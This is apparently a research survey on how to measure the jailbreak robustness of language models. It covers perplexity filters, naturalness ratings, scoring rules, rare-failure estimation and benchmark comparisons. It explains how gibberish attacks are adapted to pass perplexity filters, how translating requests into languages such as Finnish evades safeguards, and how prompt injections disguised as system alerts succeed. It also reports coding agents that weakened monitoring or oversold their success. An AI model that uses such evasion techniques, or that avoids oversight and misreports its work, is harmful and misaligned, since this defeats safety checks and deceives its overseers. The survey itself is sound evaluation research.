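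Boreiko and colleagues avoid neural networks altogether and use a table of counts. Their reference model is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. They counted how often each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens of text. The probability that token b follows token a is then:

p(b | a) = (C(ab) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

C(ab) counts how often the pair occurs, C(a) counts how often a occurs, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding 1 is called add-one smoothing. Without it, any pair missing from the collection would have a probability of zero, and a single such pair would make the perplexity infinite. If a occurs a billion times and b never follows it, smoothing gives the pair a probability of about one in a billion.

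The test slides a window of eight tokens along the input, one token at a time. A window's perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/p over its seven pairs of adjacent tokens. The input fails if any window has a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold set so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

Boreiko and colleagues prefer counts for two main reasons. A score from a fixed table is the same whichever model is under attack, so results for different models can be compared. It is also easy to interpret, because anyone can see which pair of tokens raised the score and check how often that pair occurs in the collection. A neural network's probabilities come from billions of parameters and can't be traced in a similar way. Looking up counts also takes almost no computing. However, the score depends only on pairs of adjacent tokens, so it doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense or relates to the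 sentence before.

### What can pass the test

The threshold sounds strict but allows a good deal of nonsense. Take a window in which six pairs have a probability of 1/1,000 and one has a probability of 1/10⁹, perhaps because it never occurs in the collection. The perplexity is

(10¹⁸ × 10⁹)^(1/7) = 10^(27/7) ≈ 7,200

and the window passes easily. With two of the rare pairs and five of the others, the perplexity is 10^(33/7) ≈ 51,800, and the window fails.

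No single pair could make the first window fail. The pair's probability would have to be below about 1 in 10¹⁴, but smoothing never produces a probability much below 1 in 10¹², because a token can't occur more than a trillion times in a collection of a trillion tokens.

A window can also pass without any common pairs, for example if all seven pairs have a probability of 1/38,000. For comparison, a model with no information about language that gave the same probability to each of 32,000 tokens would assign every text a perplexity of 32,000. The threshold is this high because it has to let through almost everything that occurs in ordinary text, including unusual names, typing errors and lists. The test is therefore good at excluding strings that hardly ever occur in normal writing, but it was not set to require fluent prose.

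A very low score would not guarantee that a text is readable. The string "end of the day care of the same time for the first of all" means nothing, but a bigram model would give it a low score because every pair of neighbouring words in it is common in English.

Attackers can exploit this leeway. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted GCG to their own threat model, the resulting strings had a median perplexity of 36,045, just under the limit, but were still gibberish. A success rate measured under this threat model covers every attack that passes the perplexity filter, including gibberish, so it should not be treated as a success rate for readable attacks.

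A model with a longer context, which predicts each token from several earlier ones, would assign a lower probability to strings like the one above, because their phrases don't fit together. But a count-based model can't extend its context very far. The number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length that most of the sensible sequences of six or seven words won't occur even in a trillion tokens.

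### Natural to whom?

Boreiko and colleagues also applied their test to requests in 12 languages. It rejected 0.3% of the English requests, but between 17% and 69% of those in each of the other languages that use the Latin alphabet, including 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish. It rejected none of the Chinese requests and at most 1% of those in Russian, Japanese and Korean.

A German or Finnish request is natural to people who speak the language, so the high rates must come from the reference model. The low rates are harder to explain, because one would not expect a model built mainly on English to score Chinese as more natural than German. Add-one smoothing is a likely cause. Suppose that the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as Llama 2's does, and that a Chinese token occurs 1,000 times in the collection. Any token that never follows it there gets a probability of 1/33,000. A window with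 seven such pairs has a perplexity of 33,000 and passes, although none of the pairs occur in the collection.

German is different because it shares an alphabet with English. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits many German words into pieces that are also very common in English. If a piece occurs a hundred million times and the next piece has never followed it, the pair gets a probability of about 1/10⁸. Three such pairs are enough to make a window fail if the other four have a probability of 1/1,000. The model therefore gives common pieces in an unfamiliar order a much lower probability than it gives rare pieces.

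If this explanation is right, a low rejection rate doesn't show that the test works well for a language. Nonsense made of rare Chinese characters could pass for the same reason as a polite question in Chinese. The rejection rate for a minority language might depend more on its script than on how many people speak it. A small language in the Latin alphabet would probably have a rate similar to Finnish, while text in a language with its own alphabet might pass almost regardless of content.

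Translating a request into a less common language is a known way to attempt a jailbreak, and it takes no special skill from someone who already speaks the language. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in Finnish. Under this threat model, most of the successful Finnish requests might not count, and the model's robustness score would overstate its safety for Finnish speakers. Setting a separate threshold for each language, so that 99.9% of its ordinary text passes, would remove the most obvious unfairness, but it would not help with text that mixes languages, which is common among people who speak more than one.

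Computer code raises a similar problem. Alon and Kamfonas found that short prompts with code or mathematics could have very high perplexity under GPT-2, which learned mainly from web pages. Yet it is normal for a programmer to paste an error message into a chatbot. The perplexity of such a prompt depends on how much code the reference model was trained on, and the same applies to chemical formulas, legal citations and text-message abbreviations.

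Perplexity also varies between dialects of the same language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the perplexity of real tweets in African American English and of Standard American English versions of them, using six open models. The average was between 2.4 and 5.1 times as high for the African American English tweets. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 67.7 for those tweets and 15.5 for the standard versions.

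Part of this gap may arise because a language model wrote the standard versions, and language models tend to produce more predictable text than people do. But the models also scored the standard version as more natural when the text leading up to it was in dialect, which suggests that the dialect itself lowers the score. A threshold chosen for standard English would then reject more of what speakers of the dialect ordinarily write.

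Replacing the neural network with counts might not solve this. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the filters developers use to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. If the counts came from text filtered this way, they would include too few examples of the dialect, so its ordinary phrases would look rare.

### Asking readers

Researchers can also measure naturalness by asking people. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, a program that rephrases questions until a model gives toxic answers. In the evaluation, 81 people compared the fluency of prompts from four sources: plain questions from a dataset of harmful requests, EvoTox's rephrasings, well-known jailbreak templates written by people, and prompts from AutoDAN, an attack program that alters existing jailbreaks. For each of the six pairings of sources, participants saw ten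 pairs of prompts and said which prompt was more fluent and by how much.

The researchers converted the answers to scores from −1 to 1, where 0 means equally fluent. By this measure, the plain questions were more fluent than EvoTox's rephrasings by only 0.14 and more fluent than the jailbreak templates by 0.63. The rephrasings were more fluent than the templates by 0.50. The templates and AutoDAN's prompts did not differ significantly. Ranking the plain questions, the rephrasings and the templates by perplexity gave the same order.

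The templates received low ratings even though people wrote them, so people evidently don't always find human-written prompts fluent. These templates often set up elaborate role-playing scenarios with long lists of rules, which may make them hard to read although every sentence is grammatical.

The study used a reference model trained on English novels, which predicts each word from the four before it. Large language models have learned from slang, several languages and computer code, so they may assign high probability to text that a reader of English would find strange. Using novels makes explicit whose language counts as natural, but this standard hardly suits a chatbot, since few people write to one in the style of a novel.

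Perplexity agrees with the human ratings when both are averaged over many prompts and the ratings over many raters, but individual raters often disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.37 across the six pairings. Merging "much more fluent" with "slightly more fluent" raised the range to 0.13 to 0.69. One person's opinion is therefore a poor way to decide whether a particular prompt is natural.

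Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, included gibberish in their comparison. They asked 52 people, mostly university students, to rate 20 prompts from four attack programs without telling them which program had produced which prompt. Participants found the prompts from Basani and Zhang's own program easiest to read in 79% of cases, and those from AdvPrompter in 16%. They found prompts from GCG and AutoDAN harder to interpret and more often considered them suspicious. A language model that rated the readability of 100 prompts from each program also rated GCG and AutoDAN well below Basani and Zhang's program. The researchers had an interest in their own program doing well, but the low rating for GCG is hardly surprising.

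Ratings by a language model are much cheaper than ratings by people, and some evidence suggests they are a reasonable substitute. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared many automatic measures of readability with human judgements on five datasets. Ratings by language models were consistently among the best, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.73, ignoring the sign. Correlations for the Dale–Chall formula, a traditional measure based on sentence length and difficult words, were between 0.22 and 0.52. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a language model's fluency scores with the researchers' own scores for 1,200 machine-written texts, and found that the two agreed well enough to use the model's scores.

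These two studies were not about jailbreaks, which are awkward for a language model to rate because they are written to influence language models. A language model judge may also share the preferences that make perplexity unfair to dialects. Most of the models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* chose the standard version when the researchers asked which of two sentences better continued a text in dialect. Researchers who use human raters can at least recruit speakers of the dialect or language in question.

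Human judges have limits too. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a study of how to evaluate machine-written text, had raters compare 35-word excerpts. It notes that such comparisons capture grammar and surface fluency but not whether a long text is coherent. It concludes that no single measure is flawless and recommends using several.

Human ratings and perplexity seem to agree on the clearest cases, such as a plain question and an ordinary GCG suffix. They are most likely to disagree about strings that a program has adjusted to fall just under a perplexity threshold, like the word salad with a median perplexity of 36,045. Neither the EvoTox study nor Basani and Zhang's asked people to read any such strings.

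## How does such a score become a measure of robustness?

Description length and perplexity are scores for a single input, but a model may resist some inputs and fail on others. To compare the robustness of two models, we need a rule that combines the results of many attacks, and the choice of rule can change which model looks safer.

### Five ways to combine the results

In the formulas below, s(x) is 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to the input x and 0 otherwise. K(x) is the input's description length in bits, and PPL(x) is its perplexity.

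The *unweighted worst case* ignores how simple or natural an input is:

W = max s(x)

A model fails if any input gets through, however strange. This is the standard from computer security that Nasr and colleagues defend.

A *hard limit* applies the same test to fewer inputs:

H = max { s(x) : PPL(x) ≤ τ }

Here τ is the perplexity threshold. Boreiko and colleagues' threat model works this way, although they report the share of requests that an attack unlocks rather than a single yes or no. Inputs count in full below the threshold and not at all above it, however close to it they are.

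The *minimum complexity* is the description length of the simplest attack that works:

K_min = min { K(x) : s(x) = 1 }

Minimum conversational complexity is a measure of this type. A higher value is better for the defender.

The *weighted sum* includes every successful attack but halves its weight for each extra bit:

S = Σ s(x) · 2^(−K(x))

A lower sum means the target model is more robust. If we estimate K(x) with a reference language model, 2^(−K(x)) is the probability that the reference model assigns to x, and the sum is the chance that a text drawn at random from the reference model would work as a jailbreak.

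A *curve* shows how many attacks succeed up to each level of complexity:

N(c) = number of successful attacks with K(x) ≤ c

Comparing models by their curves avoids fixing a weight or a threshold in advance, but it doesn't always give a ranking, because two models' curves can cross. Some researchers plot similar curves with the attacker's compute on the horizontal axis.

### An invented example

Suppose an attacker makes the same harmful request of two models, A and B, in five ways. The numbers here are invented.

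| Attack | Tokens | Perplexity | Description length (bits) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded request | 9 | 2,048 | 99 | works | fails |
| Plain plea | 20 | 32 | 100 | fails | works |
| Short role-play | 25 | 16 | 100 | fails | works |
| Request in heavy slang | 10 | 1,024 | 100 | fails | works |
| Gibberish string | 20 | 131,072 | 340 | works | works |

The description length is the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. The coded request has 9 tokens and a perplexity of 2,048, so its description length is 9 × log₂ 2,048 = 9 × 11 = 99 bits.

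| Measure | Model A | Model B | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted worst case | fails | fails | tie |
| Hard limit (perplexity up to 100) | holds | fails | B |
| Minimum complexity | 99 bits | 100 bits | A |
| Weighted sum | 2⁻⁹⁹ | 1.5 × 2⁻⁹⁹ | B |
| Curve: successes up to 99 bits | 1 | 0 | A |
| Curve: successes up to 100 bits | 1 | 3 | B |

The worst case is the same for both models because the gibberish string works on both. With a perplexity limit of 100, only the plea and the role-play count, and they work only on B. If we raised the limit to 3,000, the coded request would count too and the models would tie again. A is weaker by minimum complexity because its simplest successful attack is one bit shorter. B is weaker by the weighted sum because three attacks of 100 bits weigh 1.5 times as much as one attack of 99 bits. The gibberish string adds 2⁻³⁴⁰ to each sum, which is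 too little to matter.

The ordinary attack success rate also makes B look weaker, since four of the five attacks succeed against B and two succeed against A. But that result depends on which attacks the tester included. If the tester added ten variants of the coded request, A would probably look worse.

Another weakness of the five measures is that missing a working attack never makes a model look less safe and often makes it look safer. This makes it hard to compare models tested to different degrees. Burden and colleagues looked for the simplest harmful conversation with each of four models in a large red-teaming dataset. They judged the plain language model the most dangerous and a model with rejection sampling, which generates several answers and filters out the harmful ones, the least dangerous. However, the data contained 1,401 clearly harmful conversations with the plain model and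 only 22 with the other. The simplest of 1,401 conversations will usually be simpler than the simplest of 22, even if both sets come from the same distribution. The small number of successes may itself show that rejection sampling works, but a success rate would show this more directly than the simplest success does.

### Many attacks or one simple attack

In the invented example, the minimum and the weighted sum give different rankings when the simplest attacks differ by only one bit. A larger gap takes many more attacks to overcome, because outweighing one attack takes more than 2ᵏ attacks that are each k bits more complex.

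Such numbers are possible. Suppose that one model has a single successful attack of 20 bits, which weighs 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Another model resists that attack but gives way to 2²⁵ attacks of 40 bits each, about 34 million in all. Together they weigh

2²⁵ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹⁵

which is 32 times as much. By minimum complexity the second model is far more robust, since its simplest attack takes twice as many bits. By the weighted sum it is far less robust.

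The better measure here depends on how people find attacks. If many users try things roughly at random, the model with 34 million working attacks will fail more often. If one skilled attacker looks for the simplest jailbreak and posts it online, having a 20-bit attack matters more than the number of others. The choice of measure also affects how much a developer's fix appears to help. If both sets of attacks worked on the same model, blocking the 20-bit attack would double the minimum complexity but cut the weighted sum by only 3%.

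Thirty-four million attacks might also be one attack in many wordings. Suppose a pattern takes 15 bits to describe and leaves 25 free choices, each between two equally likely synonyms. Each version takes 40 bits, but all the versions together have a weight of 2⁻¹⁵, the same as a single 15-bit attack. The weighted sum is thus unaffected by choices of wording that make no difference. If we estimate the minimum from a language model's probabilities, it includes 25 extra bits for those choices. Exact Kolmogorov complexity would largely avoid this, because "take the first synonym every time" is a short instruction. So when the two measures disagree, part of the disagreement may come from how we estimate description length.

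Nobody can list 34 million attacks, but we could estimate the sum by drawing texts from the reference model and trying each one. If the sum were 2⁻¹⁵, about one text in 33,000 would succeed, so the test would be feasible. If it were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is closer to the scores of real jailbreaks, random sampling would almost certainly never find a success.

### How much the reference model matters

If a different reference model assigns an input c more bits, the input's weight in the sum falls by a factor of 2ᶜ, so modest differences between reference models' scores become very large differences in weight. For Burden and colleagues' film story, the 41-bit gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 davinci changes the weight by a factor of 2⁴¹, or about two trillion.

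If every attack gained the same number of bits, the ranking of models would stay the same. But the relative weights of attacks also depend on the reference model. The plain dialogue would weigh 32 times as much as the coded string with GPT-2, and about 524,000 times as much with Llama 2.

The same sort of change could reverse a ranking in the invented example. Suppose another reference model scored the coded request 12 bits higher and left the other scores unchanged. Model A's minimum would rise from 99 to 111 bits, so B would be the weaker model by the minimum as well as by the weighted sum. By the weighted sum, B would go from 1.5 times as weak as A to about 6,000 times.

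The minimum and the curve are less sensitive, since a 12-bit error moves them by at most 12 bits. We could also make the sum less sensitive by halving an attack's weight every 20 bits, say, instead of every bit. A 12-bit error would then change the weight by a factor of only about 1.5. But the weights would no longer be probabilities, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 20 bits to 10 or 50.

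### Weighting inputs by how often people send them

The most principled answer to this problem is to replace the reference model with actual use. Each input would then count in proportion to the probability that somebody sends it. Burden and colleagues write the resulting risk of a model M as

Risk(M) = Σ P(U) · P(C | U, M) · P(o | C, U, M) · Harm(o)

The sum runs over all users U, conversations C and outputs o. P(U) is the probability of a type of user, and P(C | U, M) is the probability that such a user has conversation C with the model. P(o | C, U, M) is the probability that the model produces output o in that conversation, and Harm(o) is how much harm that output does. If we treat every harmful answer as equally bad and the model as deterministic, the formula reduces to the weighted sum, with probabilities from real use instead of from the reference model.

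Burden and colleagues call this sum practically infeasible to compute, for four reasons:

- The possible users, conversations, outputs and harms are too many to list and often have no clear definition. People who mean no harm can also cause it.
- Representative data are hard to get and may be biased.
- The probabilities depend on one another in complicated ways and may change over time.
- The number of terms grows exponentially with the possible conversations and outputs.

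They propose conversational length and complexity as alternatives partly because of these difficulties.

We can estimate the sum by averaging the harm over a random sample of real conversations, instead of adding up every possible one. The accuracy depends on the size of the sample and on how much the harm varies, not on how many conversations are possible.

Rare failures are harder to measure. If one exchange in a million goes wrong, a test of 10,000 exchanges has only about a 1% chance of including such a failure, but a service with a billion exchanges a day would have about 1,000 of them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the probability of failures that are unlikely to appear in a test.

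### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, was an early attempt to do this for language models. It used tiny models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial sources of input, such as random English words. The "failure" was a harmless one in which the model ranked one chosen token as the most likely continuation. Wu and Hilton picked tokens for which this happened with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To know the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. The estimation methods could use only 2¹⁶ runs, about 65,000.

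The methods that worked best used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change:

P(failure) = average of s(x) · p(x)/q(x), for inputs x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the input's probability in ordinary use. If a search produces an input 1,000 times as often as ordinary use does, each success with that input counts as one thousandth of a success.

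One of Wu and Hilton's methods adapted the GCG search in this way, and they note that any red-teaming method can be used similarly if we can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). In principle, this would let a robustness score include gibberish attacks without treating them as ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton could compute the ratio because they had defined p(x) themselves, but for real users p(x) is unknown, which is why the risk formula is difficult to use.

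Importance sampling also fails if the search finds no successful input, since the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton therefore tried methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate from it. These methods performed worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Extrapolation could still have an advantage where attacks are very hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled value computed from its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

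Parulekar and Liu continued this work on the same kind of small model in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. For the one-layer and four-layer models, it had a smaller error than Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure might sensibly prefer it for that reason, despite its larger error under equal weighting.

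### Forecasts from realistic questions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) moved to commercial models and questions in ordinary language. They start from a question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A chatbot's answers vary between tries, so a question that the model refuses in a test may still have a small chance of eliciting that behaviour.

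If n questions have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the *worst-query risk* is the largest of these. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each question once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For example, 100,000 questions that each have a probability of one in 100,000 give an aggregate risk of about 63%, although none of them is a reliable jailbreak.

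Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of questions, and that its logarithm roughly follows a power law. Suppose the largest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in questions halved the exponent, so we would expect 10⁻² among 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and extrapolate.

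Jones and colleagues' main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 questions about each substance. To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, using between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 questions.

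Of the forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the range of settings tested, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts matter more than high ones because they give developers a false sense of security.

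One fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. So in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked whether each contained a revealing keyword. Their predictions had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. 75% of the time, they correctly predicted whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

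These results suggest that developers can forecast quite rare failures from a modest test, but only for questions from the same source as the test. The experiment weights each question by how likely one question-writing model was to produce it. Jones and colleagues assume that questions after release will come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers won't adapt to the model. They hope that developers can get a representative sample from records of past use or a small trial release.

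### Searching for likely failures

Researchers can search for likely failures instead of estimating how often failures occur. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) borrowed an approach from the testing of self-driving cars and robots, where engineers look for the most probable ways a system could fail. The team trained a language model to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that would lead another model to write something unsafe. They rewarded both unsafe text and low perplexity, measuring perplexity with the model under attack.

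Hardy and colleagues' attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 5.1 times the success rate of an earlier approach, and the inputs were 2.1 times as likely under the model. The model had no assistant training, so this is weak evidence about jailbreaking a chatbot with safeguards. They could also trade success against naturalness by changing how much low perplexity counted in the reward. The result is a real example of a success curve, though it uses perplexity instead of description length and covers only one attack method.

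Later work has aimed at prompts that ordinary users might write. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) presents a way to train a model, called an investigator, to find prompts that produce a described behaviour. The training objective includes a term that keeps these prompts fluent. But if the behaviour is very rare, nearly every attempt fails and the investigator has almost nothing to learn from.

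Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this problem in 2025 with the *propensity bound*, or PRBO. A summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a written criterion. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann explains that a separate model proposes answers, which gives the investigator a smoother reward.

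The general idea is easiest to see with a single answer. If a model would give one particular harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion, the probability of getting some harmful answer must be at least one in a billion. A tester can calculate this number without waiting for the model to produce the answer. With many proposed answers, a standard bound is

log P(harmful answer) ≥ average of [ log p(y) − log q(y) ], for answers y drawn from q

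where p is the model under test and q is a proposal model that writes only harmful answers. An investigator can then tell whether a change to the prompt has raised the bound from one in a billion to one in a million, even though both prompts would almost certainly fail in a direct test.

Transluce used the PRBO to search for failures in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and found that some of them encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. In Burden and colleagues' formula, the PRBO concerns P(o | C, U, M), the probability of an output given the conversation. It doesn't measure P(C | U, M), the probability that a user has that conversation. Schwettmann makes the same point about Transluce's search methods, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulations of users.

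### Harm that users meet by accident

Harm that users don't seek should be weighted by how often people use the input that causes it. Someone who asks for advice does not choose the wording to get past a safeguard, so past conversations are a reasonable guide to future ones. If people ask one question ten times as often as another, a harmful answer to it will do ten times the damage of an equally harmful answer to the other.

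Such failures do occur with plain questions. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models for surprising responses to a single message. *WeirdChat*, their catalogue from Transluce, lists more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. For each pattern, they generated many more responses to estimate how often it occurred. Some appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all.

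These percentages apply once someone has sent the prompt. The share of all users who will meet the behaviour also depends on how many people ask something similar. An exact prompt of ordinary length is so improbable that two users will rarely write the same one, but a category of prompts, such as questions about a family's medical debts, can be common even if every prompt in it is unique.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole categories of questions that are broad enough to come up in real use but specific enough to reliably make a model violate its developer's description of how it should behave. This is similar to adding up the weights of many wordings instead of scoring only the simplest one.

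If records of real use are available, testers can count failures in a random sample of sessions instead of estimating each input's probability. Common inputs automatically count more because they appear more often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports such counts for AI agents that write software. In a collection of sessions called SWE-chat, agents severely weakened or avoided monitoring in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severely oversold their success in 1.8% of 4,788. In transcripts from Transluce, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627. A rate from one group's use can therefore be far from the rate in another's. The agents, tasks and users may all have differed, so these counts don't show which of them mattered.

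This kind of count still needs a large sample. If testers find no failures in 5,000 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000. That would be 600 failures a day in a service with a million daily sessions.

### Why attackers break the estimate

Attackers choose inputs they expect to work rather than drawing them at random from what people usually type. They keep the ones that work and may share them, so a jailbreak that nobody has ever sent can become common within days of someone posting it. Wu and Hilton argue for studying very rare failures partly because an attacker can make a rare input common.

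The risk formula can still describe this situation, because it makes the probability of a conversation depend on the model. A working jailbreak attracts more users than a broken one. It is a mistake to measure how often people send each input today and assume those frequencies will stay the same after a change in the model, its safeguards or public knowledge of its weaknesses.

Suppose two jailbreaks work on a chatbot, and attackers use one in 99% of their attempts and the other in 1%. If the developer blocks the popular one, a score weighted by past use improves by 99%. The number of harmful answers will fall by about as much at first, but it will return to roughly its earlier level if attackers switch to the other jailbreak and that one works equally well.

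Attackers can also repeat a question that usually fails. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single question worked reliably. A low elicitation probability therefore offers little protection unless the developer limits the number of attempts or notices the repeated failures.

Searching for the worst input does not solve the problem by itself. Jones and colleagues observe that an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss real failures because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops too early.

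## Do readable attacks succeed more often than gibberish ones?

Readable attacks have usually succeeded more often than gibberish ones on stronger closed models, and wherever skilled people take part in the attack. On small open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, attacks that contain gibberish have the highest success rates in the most careful comparison so far.

### Five attacks under one perplexity limit

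Boreiko and colleagues ran five attack programs on 300 HarmBench requests against ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, all given the same safety instructions. Two of the programs, GCG and PRS, search for gibberish. PRS combines a random search with a hand-written prompt. The other three are designed to produce fluent text. PAIR uses a language model to reword the request, AutoDAN evolves a passage to put before the request, and BEAST adds words after the request that are likely according to the target model.

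Boreiko and colleagues first ran each program without their perplexity filter, then applied the filter to the attacks it had found, and finally adapted the program to the filter. The adapted GCG considers only token swaps that pass the filter. The adapted PRS also draws its swaps from the 100,000 most common pairs of tokens. The other three programs discard any candidate that fails the filter.

| Attack | What the program changes | No limit | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
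|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 25 tokens inside a hand-written template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 20 tokens after the request | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | a passage before the request | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | the wording of the whole request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | up to 40 tokens after the request | 10% | 9% | 10% |

These are averages over the ten models. The paper reports 9% for unchanged GCG with the filter in place, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 1%.

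The last column shows that gibberish attacks still work against a perplexity filter on these models when the search takes the filter into account. PRS loses only 7 percentage points and GCG only 4, and both still have higher averages than the three programs that were meant to write fluently. A tester who ran only the unchanged attacks would wrongly conclude that the filter defeats gibberish and that readable attacks are the main danger.

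But the adapted attacks were still gibberish. For Llama 2 7B, the median perplexity of the PRS strings, measured with the model itself, fell from 784,487 to 56,338, which is far above that of ordinary prose. The benchmark doesn't show how well PRS would do if it had to write sentences.

### What explains the lead of PRS?

PRS places the request and a random-looking string inside a template that a person wrote, whereas GCG adds a string to the bare request. Both use gibberish, so gibberish alone can't explain the 58-point lead of adapted PRS over adapted GCG. The template probably accounts for much of that lead, though the two programs also search differently. Separating these causes would require running the template without the string and putting a readable attack inside the same template.

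GCG is the fairer example of a gibberish attack, and its lead over fluent attacks is small and varies by model. After adaptation, it succeeded more often than each of the three fluent attacks on six of the ten models, but at least one fluent attack did better on the other four. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, AutoDAN succeeded on 50% of requests and GCG on 30%.

The readable side of the comparison was also fairly weak. PAIR can only be as persuasive as the language model that writes its prompts, and Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023. They gave it 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, for a maximum of 60 prompts per request, while PRS could take up to 100,000 steps. The attacked models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are poor evidence about current ones.

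The choice of attack also affects which model looks safest. Llama 2 7B was the most robust of the six Llama models under the adapted PRS, with an attack success rate of 63%, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B was the least robust, at 96%. Under the adapted GCG, Llama 2 7B was the least robust, at 24%, and Llama 3.1 8B was at only 7%. A developer and a critic could therefore cite different attacks to support opposite claims about whether safety had improved between the two generations.

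### Stricter limits

The filter in the main benchmark lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues also tested stricter thresholds on the first 50 requests, with Llama 2 7B as the target. With a filter that let through only 95% of ordinary text, PRS had a success rate of about 25% at most. A strict enough limit on naturalness can therefore remove most of a gibberish attack's effectiveness, at least with the search methods they used.

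But a filter this strict would reject one in twenty pieces of ordinary text, a hundred times the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged. Using the stricter limit only to compare attacks harms nobody, but it makes the measurement less representative of what an attacker could do against a real service.

Boreiko and colleagues then filtered by the target model's own perplexity, as earlier defences had, instead of by their table of word pairs. On the same 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time with the table. It also succeeded 62% of the time when the filter used Llama 2, the target model, to score short windows of text. The strings PRS found against this filter also passed one that scored the whole prompt.

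The difference was that the search against the model's own perplexity used about 4.5 times as much computing as the search against the table, even though it was allowed only a tenth as many steps. The success of PRS supports Jain and colleagues' view that earlier searches failed against such filters because the methods were weak. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this kind of filter gives a false sense of security, because an attack that fails for lack of computing looks the same in the results as one that cannot work.

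### When a stronger language model writes the attack

A newer experiment used a much better writer for the readable attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP, a relative of PAIR. In TAP, one language model writes several candidate attacks and another scores the results. The program keeps the best candidates, has the first model improve them, and repeats the process.

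They tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, so an attack succeeds if an AI agent obeys an instruction planted in an email or document. The results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but a program can check whether the agent carried out the instruction, such as by sending an email or moving money, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

With GPT-5 writing the attacks, TAP succeeded in about 45% of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GCG succeeded in 23% to 24%, even though, unlike TAP, it could use the model's internals. TAP's readable attacks were typically written to look like a system alert or an order from an administrator.

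The success of readable attacks depended heavily on which model wrote them. Hofer and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, wordings that work for many different tasks. Universal TAP, whose attacks are readable, succeeded 45.2% of the time with GPT-5 as the writer, compared with 24.1% for universal GCG, whose attacks are gibberish. With the smaller GPT-5 mini as the writer, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, even though the target and tasks were the same. This makes PAIR's low scores in the earlier benchmark much less surprising.

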